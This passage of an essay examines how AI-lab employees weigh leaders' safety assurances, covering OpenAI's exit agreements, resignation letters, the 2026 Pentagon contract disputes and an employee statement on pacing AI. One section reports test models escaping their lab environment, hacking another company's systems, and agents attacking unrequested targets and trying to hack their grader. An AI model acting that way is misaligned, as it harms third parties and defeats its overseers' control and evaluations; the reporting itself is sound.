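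Now suppose that an exit agreement reduces the share of people leaving over safety who speak out from 60% to 2%. A quiet departure is then almost no evidence about why someone left, so her estimate of the chance that it was over safety should stay at about 50%. But if she doesn't know about the agreement, she will still lower it to 29%. After ten quiet departures, she will think that about three people left over safety, when the best estimate is five.

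The ban on mentioning the agreement therefore did separate harm. If employees had known that departing colleagues were barred from criticizing the company, a polite farewell would have been merely uninformative, but keeping the restriction secret made it misleading. Employees can be misled in this way even if every executive tells the truth. They would also lose a way to check whether executives are truthful, since the people best able to contradict those executives have often just left.

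Once the terms were public, staff had reason to reconsider every friendly farewell since 2019. Ilya Sutskever had posted his only days earlier. He and Jan Leike had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", and Fortune (2024) noted that he endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati by name. Six months earlier, he had told the board that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. He may have trusted the company to succeed in spite of its chief executive, but a colleague who read only the farewell would not have learned of the accusation.

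### Jan Leike's statement and the reply

Leike's first message was just "I resigned." On 17 May, the day Piper's article appeared, he explained why in a series of posts on X. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and worried that it was not on course to solve the problems they would raise.

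The complaint about computing power was easier to check than most because OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team's work in July 2023. Fast Company Middle East noted that Leike's posts raised questions about that pledge, and the team reportedly never got the full amount. Leike also told the colleagues he was leaving behind, "The world is counting on you," and urged them to change the culture.

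In his first reply, Altman wrote "He's right" and said that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. Admissions should generally move a listener more than reassurances because they are rarer, but almost any executive would admit that a company has more to do on safety, even one who thought the balance between safety and products was about right.

On Saturday Altman and Brockman published a longer answer, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* gives in full. They credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks, calling early for international governance and laying the foundations for safe releases. They said the future would be harder than the past and that no proven playbook existed. They did not mention computing power, or that OpenAI had disbanded Leike's team and was spreading its work across the company.

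Their most useful sentence for an employee trying to judge them was "we're not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar for releases", and they added that it was fine if this delayed launches. This was easy to write, but postponing a valuable product would have been stronger evidence of commitment because it would lose the company money, and staff would be able to see whether it happened. The end of the superalignment team was harder to interpret, because spreading safety researchers around a company can put them closer to the products but can also leave nobody in charge of the long-term problem.

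### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Five were current employees, four at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The other eight were former employees, seven of them from OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The two former employees may have doubted the company's new promises, or had an unrelated reason, such as a new employer who dislikes publicity.

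The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
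4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of what the first request asked for, but the request's wording about economic benefits would also cover exclusion from share sales. The fourth request goes furthest in asking that staff be free to go public where no adequate anonymous channel exists. The signatories accepted that people should use such a channel first where there is one. They thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help enough, because it deals mainly with illegal acts.

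The letter contains no specific allegation against any company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying press coverage, from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. The company denied this at the time. Confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin, as Platformer suggested, but the signatories might also have had nothing specific to reveal. Outsiders could not tell how much they knew.

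### What the resignation letters report

People may resign from a lab because they have come to think AI is more dangerous, because they always feared it and no longer trust their bosses to handle it, or because they lost an argument about budgets or principles. Losing trust can also raise a person's estimate of the danger, if they think the company's conduct will affect the outcome. But a letter that describes only a lost argument is poor evidence that the writer's beliefs about risk have changed.

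Leike's posts are mostly about resources and priorities. He called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor", but this view wasn't new. Piper quotes a recruitment page for Leike's team that had already warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leike seems instead to have lost confidence in OpenAI's direction, and he blamed its choices rather than anything its leaders had said.

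Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 on much better terms. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wanted to be more independent, and felt he had already told the leadership most of what he had to say. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He still encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it.

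The only change of mind Brundage reported was about politics. He used to think that forecasting when AI would reach certain abilities was often a poor use of time, but had since decided that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the matter as urgent. He also wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day, and that he was sure his own analysis had suffered from "some bias". He did not name any message from leaders as the source of this bias, and daily contact with colleagues may well have contributed more to it than leaders' speeches did.

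Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against AI misuse and other risks. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) printed his February 2026 farewell letter in full. His letter contains the most alarming line of the three: "The world is in peril." He wrote that the peril came from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He complained that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he had seen the same thing in himself and in society at large. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic dropped a major safety pledge that same month, but Sharma did not mention it, so his letter is no evidence that this influenced his decision to leave.

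| Writer | Reports a higher estimate of AI risk? | Reports lost trust in leaders? | Conflict over resources or values | Leaders' message named as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | No | Yes, in the company | None stated | No |
| Leike, 2024 | No, but thinks OpenAI is off course | Largely implied | Computing power and priorities | No |
| Brundage, 2024 | No | No | Limits on publishing | No |
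| Sharma, 2026 | No | No | Pressure on values | No |

Kokotajlo's entry is based on one sentence quoted by Piper, in which he explained that he had left after "losing confidence" that OpenAI would act responsibly when AGI was arriving. Of the four entries, this one most plainly reports a changed belief, and the belief was about OpenAI's conduct.

Other departing employees expressed different views of leadership and risk. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, told colleagues that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing" in alignment research, which is hard to reconcile with what Leike had said three months earlier. Steven Adler, whose exit Fortune (2025) reported, left because he feared the race to build AGI, a danger that no single company's leaders could remove. Someone who thinks the danger is severe may reasonably join a lab as well as leave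 one. A few days before Sharma's last day, his colleague Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become head of preparedness at OpenAI, warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

Departures can also cause further departures. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, decided to leave after he left and OpenAI dissolved his team. When she left in late 2024, she told colleagues that she had been unsettled by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. As with the signatures of November 2023, each exit changed the situation in which the next person decided what to do, even if it changed no one's view of AI.

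### The letters nobody wrote

Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, estimated to Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. His figure doesn't come from company records, but many people did leave, and Fortune (2024) listed eight besides Leike and Sutskever, including Schulman. Leike's posts don't explain why the others left, and given Schulman's note, it would be wrong to assume they all agreed with Leike.

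A bigger gap is that resignation letters leave out the people who stayed. If a leader reassures a worried employee and she stays, she writes no letter, so even a complete collection could not show how often leaders' messages work. It is also only weak evidence against the influence of those messages that the writers cite no speech or memo among their reasons, since people are often unaware of what influenced them.

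Axios wrote that the May 2024 exits could have been a sign of a wider divide inside OpenAI, or the last of the dissent against its strategy of moving fast. Many of the remaining employees shared Leike's worries if the first interpretation is right, but few did if the second is. Leike's posts are little evidence for either, because he would probably have written much the same thing in both cases.

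Departing employees also tailor what they write to their readers. Brundage was planning a nonprofit and looking for people to work with, and OpenAI had offered it funding and early access to models. He thanked Altman and Kwon, among many others, for comments on drafts of his post. This doesn't make the post insincere, and he openly discussed whether accepting the support would compromise his independence. But he was blunter in his parting words to colleagues, warning that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink" (quoted in Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*).

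How widely a letter spreads does not show how well founded it is. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million. The post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. The argument had hardly changed since 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), but public opinion had since turned against data centres, and people tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they see it.

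### Is a costly exit more credible than a survey answer?

Despite these gaps, a resignation can be better evidence of lost trust than a survey answer, because employees give up nothing by ticking a box. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a huge sum to remain free to criticise OpenAI. Suppose that 5% of employees who had lost trust in a company would do that, and only 0.5% of those who still trusted it. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an observer who had thought there was a 20% chance that Kokotajlo had lost trust should raise that estimate to 71%. In a survey, perhaps 80% of employees who had lost trust would say so, but so might 20% of the others, after a bad week or a poor pay rise. That ratio is only 4, and would raise the observer's estimate from 20% to 50%.

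The expensive act is therefore stronger evidence about the person who performs it. But in this example, 95% of the people who have lost trust would never perform it, while a survey they believed to be anonymous would reach most of them. As with leaders' costly signals, Kokotajlo's sacrifice is strong evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that he was right to.

Most people who leave give up less than he did. Leading labs compete for experienced researchers, so someone who resigns from one can often find similar work at another, as Schulman and Scandinaro did. Since OpenAI changed its terms, people who leave and criticise it have also had less reason to fear losing the shares they have already earned. Their criticism is therefore slightly weaker evidence that they believe what they say, but many more people can afford to speak.

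## Military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2018 to 2026

Staff can judge a military contract more easily than a firing, because the company either signs or refuses, and when parts of the text become public, employees can compare what executives told them with what executives agreed to. This happened at Google in 2018 and again in 2026, and at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February 2026.

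### Google, from Project Maven to Gemini

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. When employees objected in early 2018, Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The employees quoted her in a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They did not accuse her of lying, but replied that she had ruled out only a few direct uses, and that the military could easily turn the technology to those uses once Google delivered it.

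More than 3,000 people had signed by early April, and the total later approached 4,000. About a dozen resigned. In June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. The company then published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the protests contributed to Google's withdrawal. However, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Greene's assurances had failed to satisfy several thousand people, though nobody knows how many others accepted them.

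People who disliked weapons work could later join Google because of the written pledge in its principles, so the pledge probably affected who worked there as well as what they thought of the company. Google removed it in February 2025. In an interview for Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher described a long-standing "pride in doing AI for good". The researcher now feared that others would use the same work to harm people, with too little oversight.

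By April 2026, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Unlike the OpenAI staff letter of 2023, their letter made claims about the technology's dangers. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their statement that "these systems can centralize power". They added that the systems make mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reported that they also thought working so close to the technology made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses.

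Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered in a memo the next day. According to Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he wrote that the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments but did not directly confirm that a contract existed. The press had already reported the contract, which stated that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts thought this wording put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "Shameful" on X.

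Walker gave his readers much less to dispute than Greene had with her specific claims in 2018. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, or even the protest letter, because the company had never clearly announced that it was negotiating a deal or had signed one. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In Granovetter's terms, employees who cannot see how many colleagues object will not know when their thresholds have been met. For these reasons, and because layoffs had made protest riskier, the 2026 letter's lower total of about 1,000 signatures by early May is poor evidence that staff were less worried than in 2018.

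Google did not change course, and in May some of DeepMind's British staff asked it to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of the CWU's members at DeepMind had voted for the bid, but this is weak evidence of what non-members think. The staff wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let people refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

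The talks did not go well, and on 12 November the unions asked a British arbitration committee to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A CWU official complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both opponents and supporters of a union. By 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). A ballot would let staff answer privately, which no open letter does, but they would be voting on a union, not on weapons or AI.

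### OpenAI, 26 February to 3 March 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had reached a crisis two months before the Google letter. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon now wanted its suppliers to permit "all lawful" uses. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, which people on all sides called red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

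On Thursday 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand. That evening Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo, which Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines". He also said he would see whether OpenAI could get its own classified deal. Executives would meet the safety teams the next day "before we decide what to do", he wrote, and an all-hands meeting would follow as soon as possible.

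The two companies' red lines sounded identical, but they treated existing law differently. Amodei wanted a ban that went further than the law because, as he had pointed out, the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. Altman proposed a contract for all uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance. An employee who read the memo closely could have seen a compromise coming, but one who remembered only the phrase "red lines" might have expected OpenAI to hold out alongside Anthropic. Hvylya, summarising a report in The Atlantic, contrasts Altman's public solidarity with the negotiations he was already conducting, though OpenAI's staff had heard about both in the same memo.

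That same day, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in the forum thread *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*. By Friday over 450 people had signed, about half of them by name, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

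On Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI held an all-hands meeting just after Trump's order. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting, based on a summary and an attendee's account. Altman told staff that an agreement was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical and human controls between a model and its users, would not force a model to perform a task it refused, and was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had troubled the leadership most. A few hours later, Altman announced on X that the deal was done.

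One of OpenAI's national security officials also told the meeting that Anthropic's talks had failed because Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts. This explanation was convenient for OpenAI because it implied that the company was giving up nothing by signing, whereas accepting similar terms would have looked like giving way if Anthropic had refused them on principle. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), "We don't know why Anthropic could not reach this deal".

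OpenAI published part of the contract in the same post on Saturday. That evening Altman took questions on X and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had wanted to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry. Kahn thought some of the executives' posts that weekend were meant for their own worried employees. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was not reassured and criticised the company on X for agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding what he called "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it".

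On Monday 2 March, Altman told staff in a memo, which he also shared publicly, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed". He wrote that he had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that OpenAI and the Pentagon were amending the contract.

Altman faced his staff again at an all-hands on Tuesday, after the United States began striking Iran over the weekend. He told employees that they might approve of attacking Iran but not of invading Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Tom’s Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes intense questions from employees, but the published extracts consist mostly of Altman's answers. He told them that Hegseth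 would make the final operational decisions. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). He was also exploring a deal with NATO.

Amodei largely shared the position behind Altman's "weigh in" line, which many people quoted as proof of Altman's indifference. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei had written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The two men disagreed about which broad uses a company should rule out beforehand. Altman's wording may still have discouraged employees from speaking up, since he told them that a whole class of objections had no influence.

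### What changed in the contract, and what changed in staff views

The changes to the contract are easy to list, because OpenAI published both the original excerpt and the additions.

| Subject | Excerpt published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
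| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered by a ban on deliberate tracking |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The surveillance terms became stronger. On Saturday Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial data. By Monday the contract forbade using OpenAI's system to track Americans with such data. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new wording a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other lawyers worried that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might permit surveillance that the government called incidental. On Wednesday another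 OpenAI official said the terms of some safeguards were "still being negotiated".

These changes also bear on how much OpenAI's staff should trust its reassurances. In Saturday's post, when asked about mass surveillance, the company had said it was "confident that this cannot happen." Two days later it added a clause to prevent it. Executives may have thought the first version was sound and changed it only to satisfy critics, or they may have found a real gap. Either way, employees could compare the original assurance with the revised text when judging the next one. Some employees asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff, which would have given them evidence that did not depend on trusting Altman.

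Nobody measured whether staff changed their views. The number of OpenAI signatories on the open letter rose from nearly 50 before the deal to 93 on 28 February, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and then only to 98 in early March. Google's count rose from 175 to 573 in the first few days and kept climbing. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures. OpenAI's total may have levelled off because Altman's explanations and the new terms satisfied staff. Signing late would also have achieved little, because the letter asked leaders to refuse a deal and OpenAI's leaders had already signed one. Some employees may also have been afraid to sign what had become a criticism of their own chief executive.

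Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was largely that the leaders had decided too quickly, which they had already conceded. Kalinowski, Gao and McLaughlin are not known to have said that a memo or meeting changed their estimate of the danger. The early signatories had taken their position before OpenAI had a deal to explain.

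Staff pressure may have helped change the contract even if Altman's messages had no effect on employees' beliefs. However, customers were also switching to Claude and outside lawyers were criticizing the contract's wording in detail, so it is impossible to tell how much the employees contributed.

### Amodei's memo to Anthropic's staff

Amodei wrote to his employees on the same Friday, within hours of Trump's order and the announcement of OpenAI's deal. The 1,600-word message went to more than 2,000 people. The Information, a technology news site, published it on Wednesday 4 March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarizes it at length.

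Amodei judged safeguards of the kind OpenAI had accepted to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued on technical grounds that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human will check its output before someone acts on it, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, and that users can often get around a refusal by misdescribing the data. He also told staff that the Pentagon had offered, near the end of the talks, to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that this phrase covered exactly the use that worried Anthropic most.

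In a passage quoted by NDTV, Amodei wrote that OpenAI's leaders accepted the deal because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", and because it had "held our red lines with integrity".

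At the end of the memo, Amodei wrote that he thought Altman's account was failing with the public and the press, and that his main concern was "how to make sure it doesn't work on OpenAI employees". He called those employees "sort of a gullible bunch" and attributed this to "selection effects". He evidently believed that a chief executive could talk staff into a false view of a contract, and that this was easier at a company that had attracted or kept trusting people. He gave no evidence for this, and nearly 100 OpenAI employees had just signed a letter supporting his own red lines. Critics who had been sympathetic to Anthropic pointed out this support, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Amodei's argument could also apply to Anthropic's employees, who had been selected too and were reading one chief executive's version of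 events.

Amodei often writes long messages to staff, but they rarely leak. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, could find only one earlier case. Employees have more reason to trust a message that its author expects to stay private, since he has no outside audience to impress. After a leak, they may wonder whether he is writing partly for the press.

On 5 March, Amodei apologised publicly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) "for the tone of the post". He said he had written the memo on a difficult day, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He did not say which of its claims he still believed, so an employee could reasonably take either the memo or the apology as more candid. That uncertainty hurts a leader who wants a reputation for telling his company the truth.

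There is almost no direct evidence of how the memo affected Anthropic's staff. No employee seems to have objected to it publicly or resigned over it, and the leaker could have been appalled by it or proud of it. There is slightly better evidence that staff influenced Amodei. Investors were pressing him to settle, but Reuters reported that he could no longer appear to give in without alienating "a core group of employees and consumers" who had been drawn to Anthropic by his stance. The memo probably made settling even harder, because he had just congratulated his staff on the company's integrity.

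### The uses of a reckless rival

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic told staff or the public that some other lab was less careful. Amodei said this about OpenAI, and Mulligan said it about Anthropic during the weekend's question session on X, claiming that Anthropic's classified systems ran with reduced safeguards and so relied mainly on usage policies. Altman warned staff at an all-hands meeting that at least one competitor, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

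Comparisons like these can strengthen people's belief in their company's mission without making them less afraid of AI. An engineer who thinks advanced AI is dangerous may feel uneasy about helping to build it. If she becomes convinced that a careless competitor would take her company's place, her fear becomes a reason to stay and work harder, and her estimate of the danger may even go up. A researcher who looked only for falling concern would miss this effect.

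Comparing their lab with a competitor can also lower the standard employees apply to it. They need evidence about their own lab to judge whether it is safe, but bad news about a competitor is enough to convince them that theirs is safer. The Decoder reported that the US military was using Claude extensively in the Iran war, through a Maven system run by the software company Palantir. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions ruled this out. An attack on OpenAI's contract would not have answered an employee's concerns about this use, but it might have made it easier for her to stop asking about it. Amodei told his staff that people saw them as "the heroes", and Weick's work suggests that they would easily accept such a flattering account.

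A chief executive's criticism of a competitor is weak evidence. Suppose Amodei would dismiss OpenAI's deal as theatre 95% of the time if it were a sham and 70% of the time if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so his criticism would raise an employee's belief that the deal was a sham from 50% to only 58%. His technical arguments deserved more weight, because an engineer could test them without trusting him.

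Criticism from inside the company that signed the deal should be weighed differently. If a particular OpenAI researcher would publicly attack a sham deal 10% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time, an attack by that researcher should raise the same employee's belief that the deal is a sham from 50% to 91%. This calculation applies only to a critic she had in mind beforehand, because in a company with thousands of employees, somebody will probably call almost any military deal a sham.

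### OpenAI and Anthropic as a natural experiment

Within one week, a customer made nearly the same demand of two similar companies. One chief executive refused and the other signed, and each explained his decision to his staff almost immediately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted "all lawful purposes", with safeguards | Refused to sign without two exceptions |
| What leaders told staff | OpenAI has the same red lines and can protect them | Anthropic held its red lines, and OpenAI's safeguards are mostly theatre |
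| Main costs | A customer boycott and public criticism | Loss of federal business and a supply chain risk label |
| Visible staff response | 98 signatures for the red lines, public criticism, at least one resignation | A leaked memo, no known public protest |

Amodei and Altman made different decisions as well as explaining them differently, so their employees' reactions don't show that Amodei persuaded his staff and Altman did not. Amodei did what the signatories of the open letter wanted, so employees who shared their view needed no persuading. A proper test would compare two leaders who explained the same decision in different ways. Comparing Google with OpenAI comes a little closer, since Google accepted similar terms and told its staff much less. About 1,000 people signed the letter at Google, but the comparison is still weak because Google has a far larger workforce and, by April, several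 other companies had made such contracts look normal.

The two workforces also differed before anyone wrote a memo. People who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and its culture interviews are meant to find applicants who share their concerns. The two groups might have reacted differently even if both leaders had sent the same message.

Anthropic's leaders also backed their words with a refusal that could have cost the company heavily. An employee who became surer of the company's mission in March may have been moved by that refusal, and would then have felt the same if Amodei had written nothing. The refusal's net cost is still uncertain. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion within a few weeks. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's action against the company was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge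 rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), which let the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic's staff were also watching outsiders attack their company, including the Pentagon's negotiator, who called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". People often become more loyal to a group when outsiders attack it.

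Leaders' messages also reached employees at other companies. Anthropic's employees could read Altman's answers on X, and OpenAI's could read in the press that Amodei thought they were gullible. Less than a week after the leak, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Altman also opposed the designation, so the OpenAI employees who signed could support Anthropic in court and still believe everything he had told them about their own contract.

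## July to September 2026: leaders who agree that the danger is real

During the disputes over military contracts, executives at Google and OpenAI mostly assured staff that they had the dangers under control. By July 2026, several AI companies' leaders were signing a warning alongside their employees. A warning from the chief executive might keep employees' beliefs about risk accurate, or it might help them live with those beliefs and keep working.

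### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal systems, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic announced at about the same time that its own models had broken into real computer systems. Both labs paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning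 about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They added that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the option to slow down later. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down now, although ABC11's headline described them as "calling for a slowdown". The statement made no demands of their employers.

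The list had 1,134 names on the first day and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Altman is not among the 20 prominent people at the top of the list, so he probably did not sign. But OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said in a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

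The statement doesn't name an organiser, and it is not clear whether the leaders signed before their staff. If Amodei signed first, Anthropic employees who added their names were agreeing with their boss, but he may have been responding to pressure from staff if hundreds of employees signed before him. News coverage of the leaders' support is unlikely to have prompted most of the signatures, since 97% of the final signatories were on the list by the end of the first day. Signing probably carried little risk at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies supported the text.

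Seventy-six signatories added comments. John Schulman, by then at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A public list of names can create common knowledge, as applause at an all-hands meeting can. This can make people readier to act together, even if all of them have thought AI dangerous for years.

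Leo Gao, who had criticised OpenAI's Pentagon contract in February, went further than the statement and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Two Google employees were surprised by AI's progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan wrote that AI kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions. Both were writing about how fast the technology was advancing, not how dangerous it was, and both had drawn their conclusions from the technology itself. Chan also mentioned that prominent AI leaders supported being able to slow down, so what leaders said may have made it easier for her to sign.

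### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the first of seven posts on X, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately".

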